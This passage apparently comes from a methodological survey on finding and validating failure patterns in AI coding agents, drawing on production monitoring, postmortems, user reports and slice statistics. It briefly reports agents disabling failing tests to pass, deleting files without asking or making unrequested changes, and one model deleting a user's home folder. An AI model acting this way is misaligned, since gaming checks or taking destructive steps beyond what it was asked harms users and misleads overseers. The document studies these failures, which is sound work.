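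Fixed rules sorted every tool call into categories such as searching, reading, editing and testing. The rules were checked against labels that six language models gave to 500 actions, keeping only the labels on which at least five models agreed. The rules matched 82.4% of these labels for the main action type, but only 68.8% for the kind of edit. No person labeled the sample, so errors that the six models share would go unnoticed.

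The researchers then found 60 pairs of configurations that used the same harness and had solve rates within one percentage point of each other. They compared each pair on six measures, including the number of actions, the share spent exploring and the number of test runs. In 58 of the 60 pairs, the two models differed clearly on at least three measures. As a control, they split repeated runs of a single configuration in half and compared the halves. These differed on at least three measures less than 1% of the time, so ordinary variation between runs can't explain the result.

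Some of the gap could arise because two models with the same solve rate may be solving different tasks, but large differences also appeared on individual tasks that both models solved every time. To fix one problem in a music library, Claude Opus 5 took 67.2 actions on average and GPT-5.6 Sol took 11.6. Sol read up to 800 lines at once, while Opus searched in many small steps, so an analyst would misjudge Opus by treating a long search as a sign of trouble.

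The harness changes behavior too. Claude Opus 4.7 made 37% of its edits with the built-in editing tool in a generic harness, compared with 92% in Anthropic's harness, Claude Code. A recurring failure in shell-based edits could therefore disappear when a team switches harnesses without changing models. The effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons, had an equally visible effect on Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code.

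| Average per run | Low effort | Medium | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 31.3 | 35.5 | 54.4 |
| Exploring and reading | 14.4 | 17.8 | 27.1 |
| Test runs | 4.7 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| Runs that reviewed the changes after the last edit | 12.7% | 24.1% | 66.8% |

A finding such as "the agent doesn't review its changes" would look like a weakness of the model at low effort and mostly disappear at the highest setting. The number of test runs showed no clear change, so more effort doesn't increase every kind of checking. Badertdinov and Golubev describe what agents do and don't try to identify which behaviors cause failures. Their results are a good reason for anyone looking for those causes to compare passed and failed runs within one configuration.

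### Failures inside passing runs

Comparing passed with failed runs also misses any bad behavior that doesn't affect the test results. Suppose an agent prints a database password to a log in 5% of its passed runs and 5% of its failed ones. The gap is zero, so an analyst who keeps only patterns with large gaps will discard this one. An agent can also pass by switching off a failing test, or delete files without asking and still finish the task. Some passing programs are wrong, but weak tests accepted them, as with the one in five patches that the stronger SWE-bench tests rejected.

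One remedy is to change what counts as a pass. *Gym-Anything* gives a run a score of zero if the agent bypassed the software it was supposed to use, however good the final result looks. Another remedy is to label bad behavior directly and ignore the outcome. This is often the only option in real use, because most requests come without tests.

*Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) looked for recurring failures in Meta's internal coding agent, which thousands of developers use. The researchers read hundreds of sessions that users had marked with a "dislike" and identified the main kinds of misbehavior. They then had a language model look for these in 42,920 randomly sampled sessions from five weeks of normal use.

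| Misbehavior | Share of sessions |
|---|---|
| Not following instructions | 16.0% |
| Repeated tool failures | 14.0% |
| Unrequested changes | 6.6% |
| Getting stuck in a loop | 5.2% |
| At least one of these | 29.2% |

Nanda and colleagues required at least 80% of the classifier's flags to be correct. They don't report how many cases it missed, so the true share could be lower or higher than 29%. An agent can loop for a while and still finish the job, so the 29% figure isn't a task failure rate.

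Newer or larger models didn't improve on everything. Claude Opus 4.5 ignored instructions less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (13.2% of sessions against 18.7%) but got stuck in loops more often (3.6% against 2.2%). Developers may have given the two models different work, which this comparison doesn't control for.

Wink monitors a session as it runs and inserts advice when it detects misbehavior, such as telling the agent to stop rereading an unchanged file. The researchers used a judge model to check the next 15 steps, and it classified the agent as recovered in 90.9% of sessions with one intervention and 79.1% of those with several. There was no comparison group for these rates, and the researchers saw agents sometimes recover before delayed advice arrived.

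A 15-day randomized trial, with Wink switched on for half of the traffic, gives a better idea of its effect. The share of failed tool calls fell from 5.29% to 5.07%, and engineers stepped in 4.2% less often per session. Both differences were statistically significant but far smaller than one might expect from a 90% recovery rate. Many of the agents would probably have recovered without help. The trial didn't measure whether the finished code was better.

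### Turning real sessions into tests

Once a team has seen a bad behavior in real sessions, it needs to check whether another model, or the next version of the same one, repeats it. Rerunning the session is often impossible because it depended on a private project or on accounts that no longer exist. *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a single decision instead of rerunning the whole session.

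The researchers studied 252,557 sessions at ByteDance from Claude Code and OpenClaw, a harness for general office tasks. Most of the agents ran on ByteDance's own Doubao models. The researchers used a cheap model to list possible misbehavior in 20,000 of the sessions and a stronger model to group the findings. For their analysis, they chose 28 recurring kinds of misbehavior that a program could locate.

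A developer can ask TraceDance for a test of one of these behaviors, or can describe a new one in plain language. The system then builds the test as follows.

1. A search rule scans the sessions for signs of the behavior, such as a failed command followed by an identical one.
2. A cheap model reads the matches and confirms the real cases.
3. TraceDance cuts each session just before the bad decision.
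4. The model under test receives everything up to the cut and writes the next turn.
5. Three judge models score that turn from 0 to 5, and it passes if the average is at least 4.

In one case, the original agent tried to install a Python package and got an error message that recommended a virtual environment. It ignored the advice, added a different option and got the same error. Given the same history, Kimi K3 created the virtual environment and passed. Claude Opus 4.8 failed after checking whether the packages were already installed, although it was clear from the history that they weren't.

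Nine models had an average pass rate of 26.7% on the 107 test sets built for the study, which contain 4,125 cases in total. Models did best when they only had to write a valid command or tool call (67.9%) and worst when they had to check something before going on (8.1%). They almost never read the log of a failed job before trying again (0.6%). Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest overall score, 33.5%, but it scored 27.8% on following the advice in error messages, compared with 57.8% for Kimi K3.

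Two annotators reviewed 100 cases, and both confirmed the original misbehavior in 84 of them. The judges' grading is harder to trust. The judges agreed with the annotators on 81% of pass or fail decisions, as often as the annotators agreed with each other. But the annotators gave most responses a failing grade, so a grader that failed everything would have agreed with them 83% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was low both for the judges (0.40) and between the annotators (0.31). The annotators passed fewer than half of the responses that the judges passed, so the true pass rates may be even lower than reported.

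Of the responses that failed a test, 38% repeated the bad behavior, while 57% avoided it but did something else that the scoring rules didn't accept. Some of that 57% may have been reasonable first steps. Responses that began by writing a to-do list passed 4.6% of the time, compared with 30.8% for other responses to the same cases. Most of the responses that began with a to-do list did nothing else in that turn, and the model might have acted correctly in the next one.

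The search rules also miss some cases. Min and colleagues had a model read sessions directly to look for three behaviors. The rules found all eight cases the model confirmed for one behavior, but only 63% and 76% of those it confirmed for the other two. For example, the rules missed problems that a user had reported in words when no tool had returned an error.

These pass rates don't measure how often agents misbehave in practice, because every test begins at a point where an agent has already misbehaved. To learn how common the behavior is, a team has to label a random sample of sessions, as Nanda and colleagues did.

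## Using failure reports from people

Users run coding tools on their own projects, with settings and hardware that no test team has tried, so they find failures that automated methods miss. Their complaints are harder to interpret than failed tests, because few include the exact request, the settings or how often the tool worked. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published accounts of investigations that began with complaints, so we can compare what users noticed with what each company's tests detected.

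### Three server faults in August 2025

In early August 2025, some users told Anthropic that Claude's answers had become worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company couldn't at first tell these complaints from normal variation in feedback. When the complaints persisted, it opened an investigation in late August and found three separate faults.

The first began on August 5, when Anthropic's system started sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs, where the answers were worse. On August 29, a routine change to how the company spread traffic across its servers misdirected many more. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.

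Updates on August 25 and 26 introduced the other two faults. One occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain Thai characters and a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The other came from a bug in the compiler that translates code for the chips, and sometimes made the system drop the most likely next token. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the result.

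The small share of requests affected helps explain why an average score would miss the first fault. Suppose misdirected requests succeeded 30 percentage points less often. If 0.8% of requests were affected, the overall pass rate would fall by 0.24 points, far too little to detect with 1,000 tasks. If 16% were affected, it would fall by 4.8 points, which might be detectable, but only if the test requests went through the same servers as users' requests. Anthropic has since decided to run evaluations continuously on its live systems. It also notes that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a fault can do damage without changing the final result.

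The effect on users was larger than the 0.8% figure suggests, because each user sent many requests and follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in that period had at least one misdirected message. Some users had much more trouble than others and many saw nothing wrong, so the reports contradicted one another. When complaints jumped on August 29, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them to that day's traffic change.

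The reports did help trace the compiler bug. Engineers first saw it in Claude Haiku 3.5, then noticed complaints about Claude Opus 3 that matched it, and reversed the update for that model too. They could never reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but reversed the update there as a precaution.

### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

A second wave of complaints, mostly about Claude Code, began in March 2026. Anthropic's executives at first attributed the problems to deliberate changes that reduced waiting times and token use, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*. On April 23, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gave a fuller explanation involving three changes.

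| Change | In effect | Sessions affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort (medium instead of high) | March 4 to April 7 | Those that used the default |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Those left idle for over an hour |
| Instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls | April 16 to April 20 | Those using Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7 |

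Anthropic's evaluations of the first change had shown slightly worse results at medium effort but much shorter waits, and the company judged the trade-off worthwhile. Many users disagreed, and the company needed their complaints to learn how much the small loss of quality mattered to them.

The second change was meant to make it cheaper to resume an old session. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history, so the model can see why it made its earlier edits. Anthropic wanted to clear old reasoning once, after an hour without activity, but a bug made the software clear it again on every later turn. Users saw an agent that forgot things and repeated itself. Anthropic did not catch the bug through code reviews, automated tests or its staff's own use, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company.

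Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not. Automated review could therefore have caught the bug, although the engineers already knew which change to examine when they ran this test.

The word limit had passed several weeks of testing. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks or evaluations it used, so it's hard to judge how much of the drop was due to chance. If a model has an 85% chance of solving each of 1,000 tasks, two runs with the same prompt will differ by three points or more about 6% of the time. The drop is more convincing because it appeared in two models. The word limit can't explain the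 complaints from March, since it only took effect on April 16.

None of these changes affected the models' weights or developers who called the models directly through Anthropic's API. The software developer Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were justified but that the models had not caused the problems. A team that searched for weaknesses in Opus 4.6 through the API would have found nothing unusual, however good its method. "Sessions left idle for over an hour" is still a usable slice, but it describes the state of the session instead of the request.

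### A user's analysis of 6,852 sessions

In April, before Anthropic published this explanation, a user opened issue 42796 on Claude Code's GitHub page. It reached a wide audience on the discussion site Hacker News, where StanAngeloff shared it under the title *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates*. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* and Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* both link the issue to Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD.

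The developer benvanik (2026) published the supporting data in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. The data cover 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls between January 30 and April 1. Claude itself produced the analysis, which counts how often particular behaviors occur, as automated trajectory analysis does.

| Measure | Jan 30 to Feb 12 | Feb 13 to Mar 7 | Mar 8 to Mar 23 |
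|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The agent's behavior clearly changed in these logs, but so did the user's work. In early March, benvanik, who had been running one to three sessions at a time, began running between five and more than ten across ten projects, and new projects may need a different amount of reading. The early period also contains only about 1,160 edits (inferred from its 72 edits without prior reading, which were 6.2% of the total), compared with roughly 15,000 in the last period.

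A script that caught phrases such as "should I continue?" fired 173 times after March 8 and never before. But the user had written the script in response to those phrases, so it may have caught none earlier only because it wasn't running yet.

The analysis linked the decline to a change that hid the model's reasoning text from users. This text was missing from 1.5% of the reasoning blocks in the logs on March 5 and from all of them by March 12. The analysis concluded that the model was reasoning less and that users could no longer see this.

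Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on GitHub and, as bcherny, on Hacker News. He called hiding the text a "UI-only change" that did not affect how much the model reasoned. The stored logs no longer contained the reasoning, so Claude could have wrongly concluded from them that the model was reasoning less.

The dates support Cherny on this point. Reads per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of February 16, more than two weeks before the text began to disappear. But the logs contain evidence that users were right about the model reasoning less. One field that remained in the logs correlated closely with reasoning length, and benvanik used it to estimate that the typical length had fallen by 67% by late February. Cherny mentioned two real changes that could have contributed. Opus 4.6 began setting its own reasoning length on February 9, and the default effort dropped to medium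 in early March.

The complaint therefore described a real symptom but was at least partly wrong about its cause. Cherny's answer was incomplete because it left out the bug that was already deleting earlier reasoning in the last week of the logs. He also described medium effort as a "sweet spot" for most users, a choice Anthropic later called a mistake.

The later explanation doesn't fully account for these logs either. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes the reported symptoms as closely aligned with the three changes Anthropic identified as causes. The kinds of symptoms do match, but the earliest change came on March 4, after most of the fall in reads per edit. The February switch to a new way of reasoning and a change in the user's work are both better explanations for the fall. Running the same tasks with the new way of reasoning on and off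 would have helped to show which was responsible, and Claude Code had a setting for this.

People who strongly believe in one cause can also keep believing in it despite evidence against it. Some users thought Claude got worse during American working hours, when demand was high. benvanik's analysis found that, after March 8, the estimated reasoning length was 18% lower outside those hours. It still concluded that Anthropic was probably rationing reasoning according to server load, partly because the length varied so much from hour to hour, although the most extreme hour had only 13 samples.

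### Complaints about OpenAI's Codex

OpenAI faced similar complaints in autumn 2025 about its coding agent, Codex (not the 2021 model of the same name). Neither the staff's own use nor the main product statistics showed a decline. According to *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), the team improved its feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had run it. They were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

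The team found several small faults but no large one. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results. A bug in how the system restricted the model's choice of tokens made some answers change language mid-sentence in less than 0.25% of sessions. Users had also complained about compaction, in which the agent summarizes a long conversation and continues from the summary. Evaluations confirmed that results got worse as the number of summaries in a session grew.

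This investigation missed one serious fault. A security feature in Codex removed certain environment variables that tell programs where to find shared libraries. Programs that Codex started then could not find fast mathematical or graphics-card libraries and silently used much slower versions. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the user johnzfitch, describes a minimal test that revealed the fault by printing the variables from inside Codex. In one benchmark, a calculation took 2.71 seconds with the fault and 0.239 seconds without it.

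The fault had been in Codex since version 0.43, released on October 1, 2025. While investigating, the team evaluated every version from 0.40 onward and found equal performance, probably because the test tasks didn't depend on the missing variables. OpenAI fixed the fault in January 2026. In its release notes, it credited the user and confirmed slowdowns of more than ten times.

In other cases the model itself makes the mistake. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. This was most common when users had given Codex full access without its usual protections and the model tried to create a temporary directory by changing the variable that points to the home folder. The model then deleted the real home folder by mistake. Those conditions are specific enough to test, unlike the original complaint that files had disappeared.

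### What ends up in an issue tracker

Zhang, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, classified 3,864 bug reports closed by December 12, 2025, from the public issue trackers of the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. They traced 21.4% to connections with other services and 15.9% to configuration and setup. Only 10.0% came from the model's behavior, including 145 reports of ignored instructions and 122 of incorrect output.

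Models may cause more than the tenth of users' problems that these figures suggest. The researchers included only closed reports labeled as bugs and removed any that turned out not to be real defects. They also didn't count an occasional wrong answer as a bug, and they note that users rarely report one. When Nanda and colleagues searched ordinary sessions at Meta, they found ignored instructions in 16.0% of them. The two percentages have different denominators, so they can't be compared directly, but they are consistent with people reporting a broken tool more readily than a model that did the wrong thing.

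### Why reports don't give a failure rate

Failure reports alone don't give a failure rate, because people don't file reports when a program works. Fifty complaints about time zones and fifty about databases could come from 500 time-zone requests and 50,000 database requests. In that case, a time-zone request would be 100 times as likely to lead to a complaint.

Reports also favor errors that people can see. The next table compares two invented failures.

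| Failure | Requests | Failed | Share of failures reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program crashes at once | 10,000 | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Reminder goes off an hour late after a clock change | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.5% | 5 |

The late reminder is five times as common but leads to a quarter as many reports. People don't report changes they haven't noticed, and most participants in the study by Zhang, Zhai and colleagues didn't directly notice when a model had switched the service in their code. A Reddit commenter quoted by InfoQ similarly says that in automated pipelines, a drop in quality can stay hidden until several tasks later.

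The people who report failures are also unusual. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes user feedback as sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe problems. The 6,852-session analysis came from someone who ran many agents at once on graphics drivers and similar software, which is far from typical use. A popular post can also encourage others to report the same symptom, so complaints may rise without any increase in failures.

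Numbers quoted during such a wave need the same scrutiny. Nolan cites a security firm that measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, but doesn't give the number of tasks or explain how the firm combined its measures. The same article cites the testing company Veracode, which found vulnerabilities in 52% of tasks with the new Opus 4.7 and 51% with the older Opus 4.1. Veracode's figures show almost no change, and they compare two models rather than one product before and after a fault.

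Another weakness of ratings and votes is that people may reward something other than quality. Zeng and colleagues saw this when they applied EvalTree to Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, and ranked 64 models within each group of requests. In a group about ethical and inclusive communication, the small models Zephyr 7B and Alpaca 13B ranked well above GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Many of the requests in that group were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that answered them over models that refused. A coding tool's "dislike" button could mislead a team in the same way if users press it when a model refuses to write malware.

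Even a good report can be hard to investigate. Anthropic's privacy rules limit when engineers can read conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback. These rules protect users, but they often kept engineers from seeing the conversations they needed to reproduce a fault. A feedback button that lets users send the relevant session is a reasonable compromise, though it adds to the self-selection in the reports.

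### Turning a report into a test

Suppose a user writes, "Reminders have been broken since the last update." A team can turn this into a test as follows.

1. Ask for the exact request, the result, and what the user expected. Record the versions of the model and the harness, the effort setting and the state of the session. Treat the user's explanation ("the last update") as one hypothesis among several.

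2. Reproduce the failure in the same public version that the user has. Then remove files, tools and instructions one at a time, and keep only what the failure needs. Rare failures take patience. A fault that affects 16% of attempts needs 18 independent runs for a 95% chance of appearing at least once, and one that affects 0.8% needs about 370. Start a new session for each run, since repeated messages in one session may all go to the same server.

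3. Find out which part of the system is responsible. Run the same model with an older harness, then a different model with the current harness, and then call the original model directly. If the reminder fails only in the newest harness, the model probably isn't at fault.

4. Write down what counts as a failure and confirm that a reference solution passes. According to Anthropic, when a strong model fails every one of many attempts, the task is usually broken.

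5. Change one detail at a time, such as the city, the date or the wording. If the program fails for Denver only when the clocks change, the team has a candidate slice. The variants should include requests with the opposite answer. Someone who asks for a reminder "in exactly 24 hours" does want 24 hours, and a careless fix for the first problem would break this one.

6. Measure the failure rate on fresh requests that fit the slice, and on similar requests that don't. Anthropic suggests starting a test collection with 20 to 50 tasks based on real failures. Those tasks are useful for checking a repair, but they can't provide the rate, because the team chose them for having failed.

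7. Search around the confirmed failure. A generated test search can start from it and look for related cases, such as recurring meetings or flights between time zones. A labeled random sample of sessions will then show how common the problem is in real use. Keep the finished test and run it on every new version of the model and the harness, because even one added line in the system prompt can affect the results.

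## Checking a slice before reporting it

People who look through a group of failures and describe what the failures share are often wrong about where the model is weak. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* with a model that detects objects in photos. They showed groups of 20 photos to 15 computer science students. Some groups came from two slice-discovery methods, Domino and PlaneSpot, and the rest were random samples of the model's failures. For each group, the students described a kind of photo on which they thought the model did badly, such as broccoli on pizza.

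The researchers then collected up to 40 photos matching each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. A description counted as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points below the model's average for that object. Of the 136 descriptions with enough matching photos, 51% were correct. The share was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the random failures. Only Domino did significantly better than the random failures.

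Groups that looked consistent were no more reliable. When at least 15 of the 20 photos fitted the student's description, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% for all groups from the two methods. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the methods pick out photos of one kind that the model got wrong and leave out similar photos that it got right.

The same thing can happen with code. Suppose a model failed 24 of a team's 120 time-zone tasks, the same 20% failure rate as on the other tasks. A method that uses the pass and fail marks to form groups might return 20 of these time-zone tasks, including 17 failures. The obvious label for that group, "time-zone tasks", would wrongly suggest that the model fails 85% of all such tasks, when it failed only 7 of the other 100.

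Newer methods have the same problem. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested methods in which a language model queries a target model and reports patterns based on its own judgment. One task was to find dishes for which the target model writes longer recipes in French than in English. The researchers tried to replicate each reported pattern with 100 new queries. They estimated that 40% to 95% of the patterns were false, depending on the method.

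Neither study tested code generators. Running programs removes some of the judgment, but a search can still select groups that did badly by chance. The table lists seven checks in the order a team should make them.

| Check | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| 1. Write the definition before collecting more data | Adjusting the definition to fit the results |
| 2. Collect new inputs that fit it, including ones the model may pass | A group that consists mostly of selected failures |
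| 3. Compare with inputs of similar difficulty and length | Mistaking hard tasks for a weak topic |
| 4. Allow for the number of slices searched | Bad luck in one of many small groups |
| 5. Vary one property at a time | A definition that is too broad, or the wrong cause |
| 6. Repeat with new samples, other harness settings and other model versions | A result that holds only for one run or setup |
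| 7. Ask people outside the search to judge the definition and some cases | Vague wording, and mistakes the searchers no longer notice |

All of this assumes the team has already audited its oracle. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark for agents. Repairing them raised scores by up to 12 points but hardly changed the ranking of 19 agents. Faults that affect every agent alike can leave a ranking unchanged and still make up most of a slice.

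### Define the slice, then collect new tasks

A good definition lets a stranger decide whether a request belongs to the slice without seeing the model's output. "Time-zone tasks" is too loose, because readers will disagree about a task that only stores a timestamp. "The program has to calculate with the local time in a named place" is easier to apply. The team should also write down how many new tasks it will run, what it will compare them with, and the smallest gap it would report. Otherwise, the team may be tempted to decide afterwards that a task the model passed wasn't about time zones.

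The new tasks must include everything that fits the definition, whether or not the model is likely to fail on it. In *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) built SemSlicer, a tool that collects such examples from existing data. The user enters a criterion, such as "Muslim" for a set of online comments. The software turns it into a yes-or-no question, which a language model answers for every comment. In the most accurate automatic version, a stronger model first labels eight comments to serve as examples.

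A keyword search can miss most of the examples that belong in a slice. In a set of hotel reviews, searching for "location" found only 6% of the reviews about a hotel's location, and searching for a longer list of words and phrases found 65%. A search for "time zone" would similarly miss a request to "call the Denver office at nine their time".

Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 slices with known members. Its average F1 score was 71.6% without human help and 75.9% when a person wrote and edited the instructions. The toxicity and sentiment models they were checking did significantly worse on 7 of the 26 slices. SemSlicer's versions of the slices were imperfect but still revealed all seven, with one false alarm. Producing each slice from a 6,000-comment dataset cost between $0.26 and $9.56, compared with an estimated $432 for human annotators.

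This is encouraging, but seven slices is a small sample, and with 26 tests at the 5% level, one of the seven could be due to chance. Mislabeled tasks also tend to make a weakness look smaller. Suppose only 70% of the collected tasks fit the definition. If those fail 45% of the time and the others fail 20%, the measured failure rate is 37.5%, so the gap shrinks from 25 points to 17.5.

*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) later tested a way to reduce the labeling, in which software chooses the errors an annotator should check, favoring those for which its predictions are least certain. On several slices of toxic comments, this gave competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the labels. A team with a few hundred coding tasks can have a person read them all instead.

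If the existing data contain too few matching tasks, someone has to write more. The writer should see the slice's definition but not the failures, because people who have read the failures tend to write similar tasks. Tasks closely related to the original ones also don't count as new. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) keeps all answers to one prompt on the same side of the split between discovery and checking. For code, variants of one template should also stay on the same side, as should bugs from one project.

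People often want to change a definition once they see what it collects. A researcher who tried SemSlicer asked for texts about gender, found many that only contained words like "she", and realized they were actually interested in unequal power. Such changes are normal, but the new definition needs to be checked on new tasks, because the old ones helped to shape it.

### Compare with tasks that are equally hard

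Suppose the model fails 45 of 100 new tasks in the slice, compared with 20% of all tasks. The 95% interval for its true failure rate in the slice is about 36% to 55%, well above 20%. But the slice's tasks may be longer or harder than average, so a fairer comparison is with 100 tasks on other topics that are just as long and difficult. If the model fails 38 of those, the gap is only 7 points, which could easily be due to chance. If it fails 20, the gap is 25 points, with a 95% interval of about 12 to 37 points.

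Extra attempts at the same tasks don't narrow these intervals much. Five attempts at each of 100 tasks might produce 225 failures in 500 programs. Treating the programs as 500 separate tasks would give an interval of 41% to 49%, which is too narrow if the model tends to fail the same tasks every time.

It's harder to decide which tasks are equally difficult. The length of the reference solution is easy to measure, but a short program can still be hard to get right. The failure rates of other models are a better guide, but matching on them hides weaknesses that all the models share. If every model is weak on time zones, the time-zone tasks will be compared with other tasks that models fail just as often.

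Ratings by experienced programmers avoid this problem but cost more. A reasonable compromise is to match tasks on length and a programmer's estimate of difficulty, then report the other models' results separately. If those models also fail on the slice, readers will know that switching models may not help.

### Allow for the number of slices searched

A search that examines many small slices will find some with high failure rates even if the model has no weak area. If a model has a 20% chance of failing any task and the search covers 200 separate slices of 20 tasks each, the average slice will have four failures. The table shows how often chance alone produces many more.

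| Failures in 20 tasks | Chance for one slice | Expected among 200 slices |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 3.2% | 6.4 |
| 9 or more | 1.0% | 2.0 |
| 10 or more | 0.26% | 0.5 |
| 11 or more | 0.056% | 0.1 |
| 12 or more | 0.010% | 0.02 |

About two slices will have nine or more failures, a failure rate of at least 45%. Someone who saw only one of those slices would calculate a probability of 1% and think the evidence was strong.

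The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted chance of error by the number of slices. To keep the chance of even one false slice below 5%, each slice has to meet a limit of 5% ÷ 200, or 0.025%, which requires at least 12 failures in 20. The correction rarely lets a false slice through, but it misses most real weaknesses in slices this small. A slice with a true failure rate of 45% would have 12 or more failures only 13% of the time.

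False-discovery control is less strict. It accepts that some reported slices will be false and limits their expected share. In the usual version, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the team calculates a probability for each of L slices, as in the table's middle column, and sorts them from smallest to largest. It then finds the largest rank r for which

$$p_{(r)} \le \frac{q\,r}{L}$$

and accepts the top r slices. Here q is the share of false slices that the team will tolerate on average.

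Suppose q is 10% and the search finds two slices with 12 failures, three with 11, three with 10 and four with 9. The eighth slice has a probability of 0.26%, which is below its limit of 10% × 8 ÷ 200 = 0.4%. The twelfth has a probability of 1.0%, above its limit of 0.6%. The team accepts eight slices, whereas it would accept two under Bonferroni. The method's guarantee depends on how the slices are related, so a search with many overlapping slices needs more care.

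It is usually better to be lenient during the search and strict on new tasks. If the team follows up every slice with at least eight failures, it will include about six that are due to chance, but also three quarters of the slices with a true failure rate of 45%. If the team then tests eight candidates on 100 new tasks each, the correction only has to cover eight tests, so 31 failures in 100 are enough. A slice with a true failure rate of 45% will reach that number more than 99% of the time.

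A team may not know how many slices a search has covered, for example when a language model has read the failures and suggested a few patterns. The team can then shuffle the pass and fail marks among the tasks, run the whole search again and record the worst slice it finds. Repeating this many times shows how bad a slice can look by chance. EvalTree leaves such corrections to its users. Its tree doesn't depend on the marks, so users only need to repeat its tests after each shuffle.

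A difference found while searching for slices can shrink a lot on new data. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) tested 34 properties of questions about long documents to see whether any affected Claude Haiku 4.5's error rate. One property, a high density of names and similar phrases, was associated with a 36-point difference in error rates during the search, but only a 5-point difference on held-out questions.

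Repantis and colleagues also warn that an empty result is weak evidence that no failure slice exists. In simulations with about 75 to 80 examples for discovery and as many for checking, their procedure confirmed a real 10-point difference less than 4% of the time. It reached an 80% success rate only when the difference was about 36 or 37 points. Their rule requires a slice to pass two tests, but detecting a small difference takes many examples under any rule. For example, an 80% chance of distinguishing a 30% failure rate from a 20% one requires about 290 tasks in each group.

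Adding tasks until the result becomes significant is another way to be fooled. If a team tests its data at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first result below 5%, its chance of a false alarm rises to about 14%. Madras and colleagues avoid this with e-values, which turn evidence into something like winnings from a bet. The team starts with one dollar and bets against the assumption that the slice is no weaker than the rest. If that assumption is true, the bets don't make money on average, however long the team continues. A probability p from a new batch of tasks becomes

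$$e = \kappa\,p^{\kappa-1}$$

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the team chooses beforehand. With κ = 0.5, a batch with p = 0.01 multiplies the winnings by 5, so three such batches turn one dollar into 125. If a single slice stands out among eight candidates, it needs 80 dollars to pass at a false-discovery limit of 10%.

The method's guarantee also holds for overlapping slices. In experiments by Madras and colleagues, it lowered the false-discovery rate to roughly the 10% target. Half of the queries went to testing instead of searching, and the methods found 36% fewer true patterns on average. Their own procedure, DISCO, recovered more true patterns because it doesn't require fixing the number of candidates in advance.

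### Find the boundary and the cause

A slice can pass every statistical test even when its description is slightly wrong. Pope and colleagues showed this by instructing a model to adopt one of 36 personas and having software describe how its answers had changed. Another model then tried to tell the altered answers from the originals using only the description. About 99% of the descriptions passed this test on new prompts, but only about two thirds identified the persona. Most of the others named a related but less specific trait.

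To narrow a description, the team changes one property of the request at a time. ProbeLLM does something like this by pairing failures with similar questions that the model answered correctly. In the next table, a team has written 50 reminder requests in six versions each. The numbers are invented.

| Version of the request | Failures in 50 |
|---|---|
| Same time tomorrow, Phoenix | 9 |
| Same time tomorrow, Denver, ordinary night | 10 |
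| Same time tomorrow, Denver, night of a clock change | 30 |
| In exactly 24 hours, Denver, night of a clock change | 8 |
| Third version plus an irrelevant sentence | 29 |
| Third version plus "the clocks change tonight" | 12 |

The model handles local time well on nights without a clock change, so "calculates with the local time in a named place" was too broad. A better definition is "requests for the same local time on another day, with a clock change in between". In the last row, the model mostly gets the calculation right when the prompt mentions the clock change, so it may fail in the other cases because it overlooks the date.

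The irrelevant sentence controls for the effect of adding any words at all. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) turns this idea into a formal test of whether a change in the prompt affects a model's responses more than meaningless rewording does.

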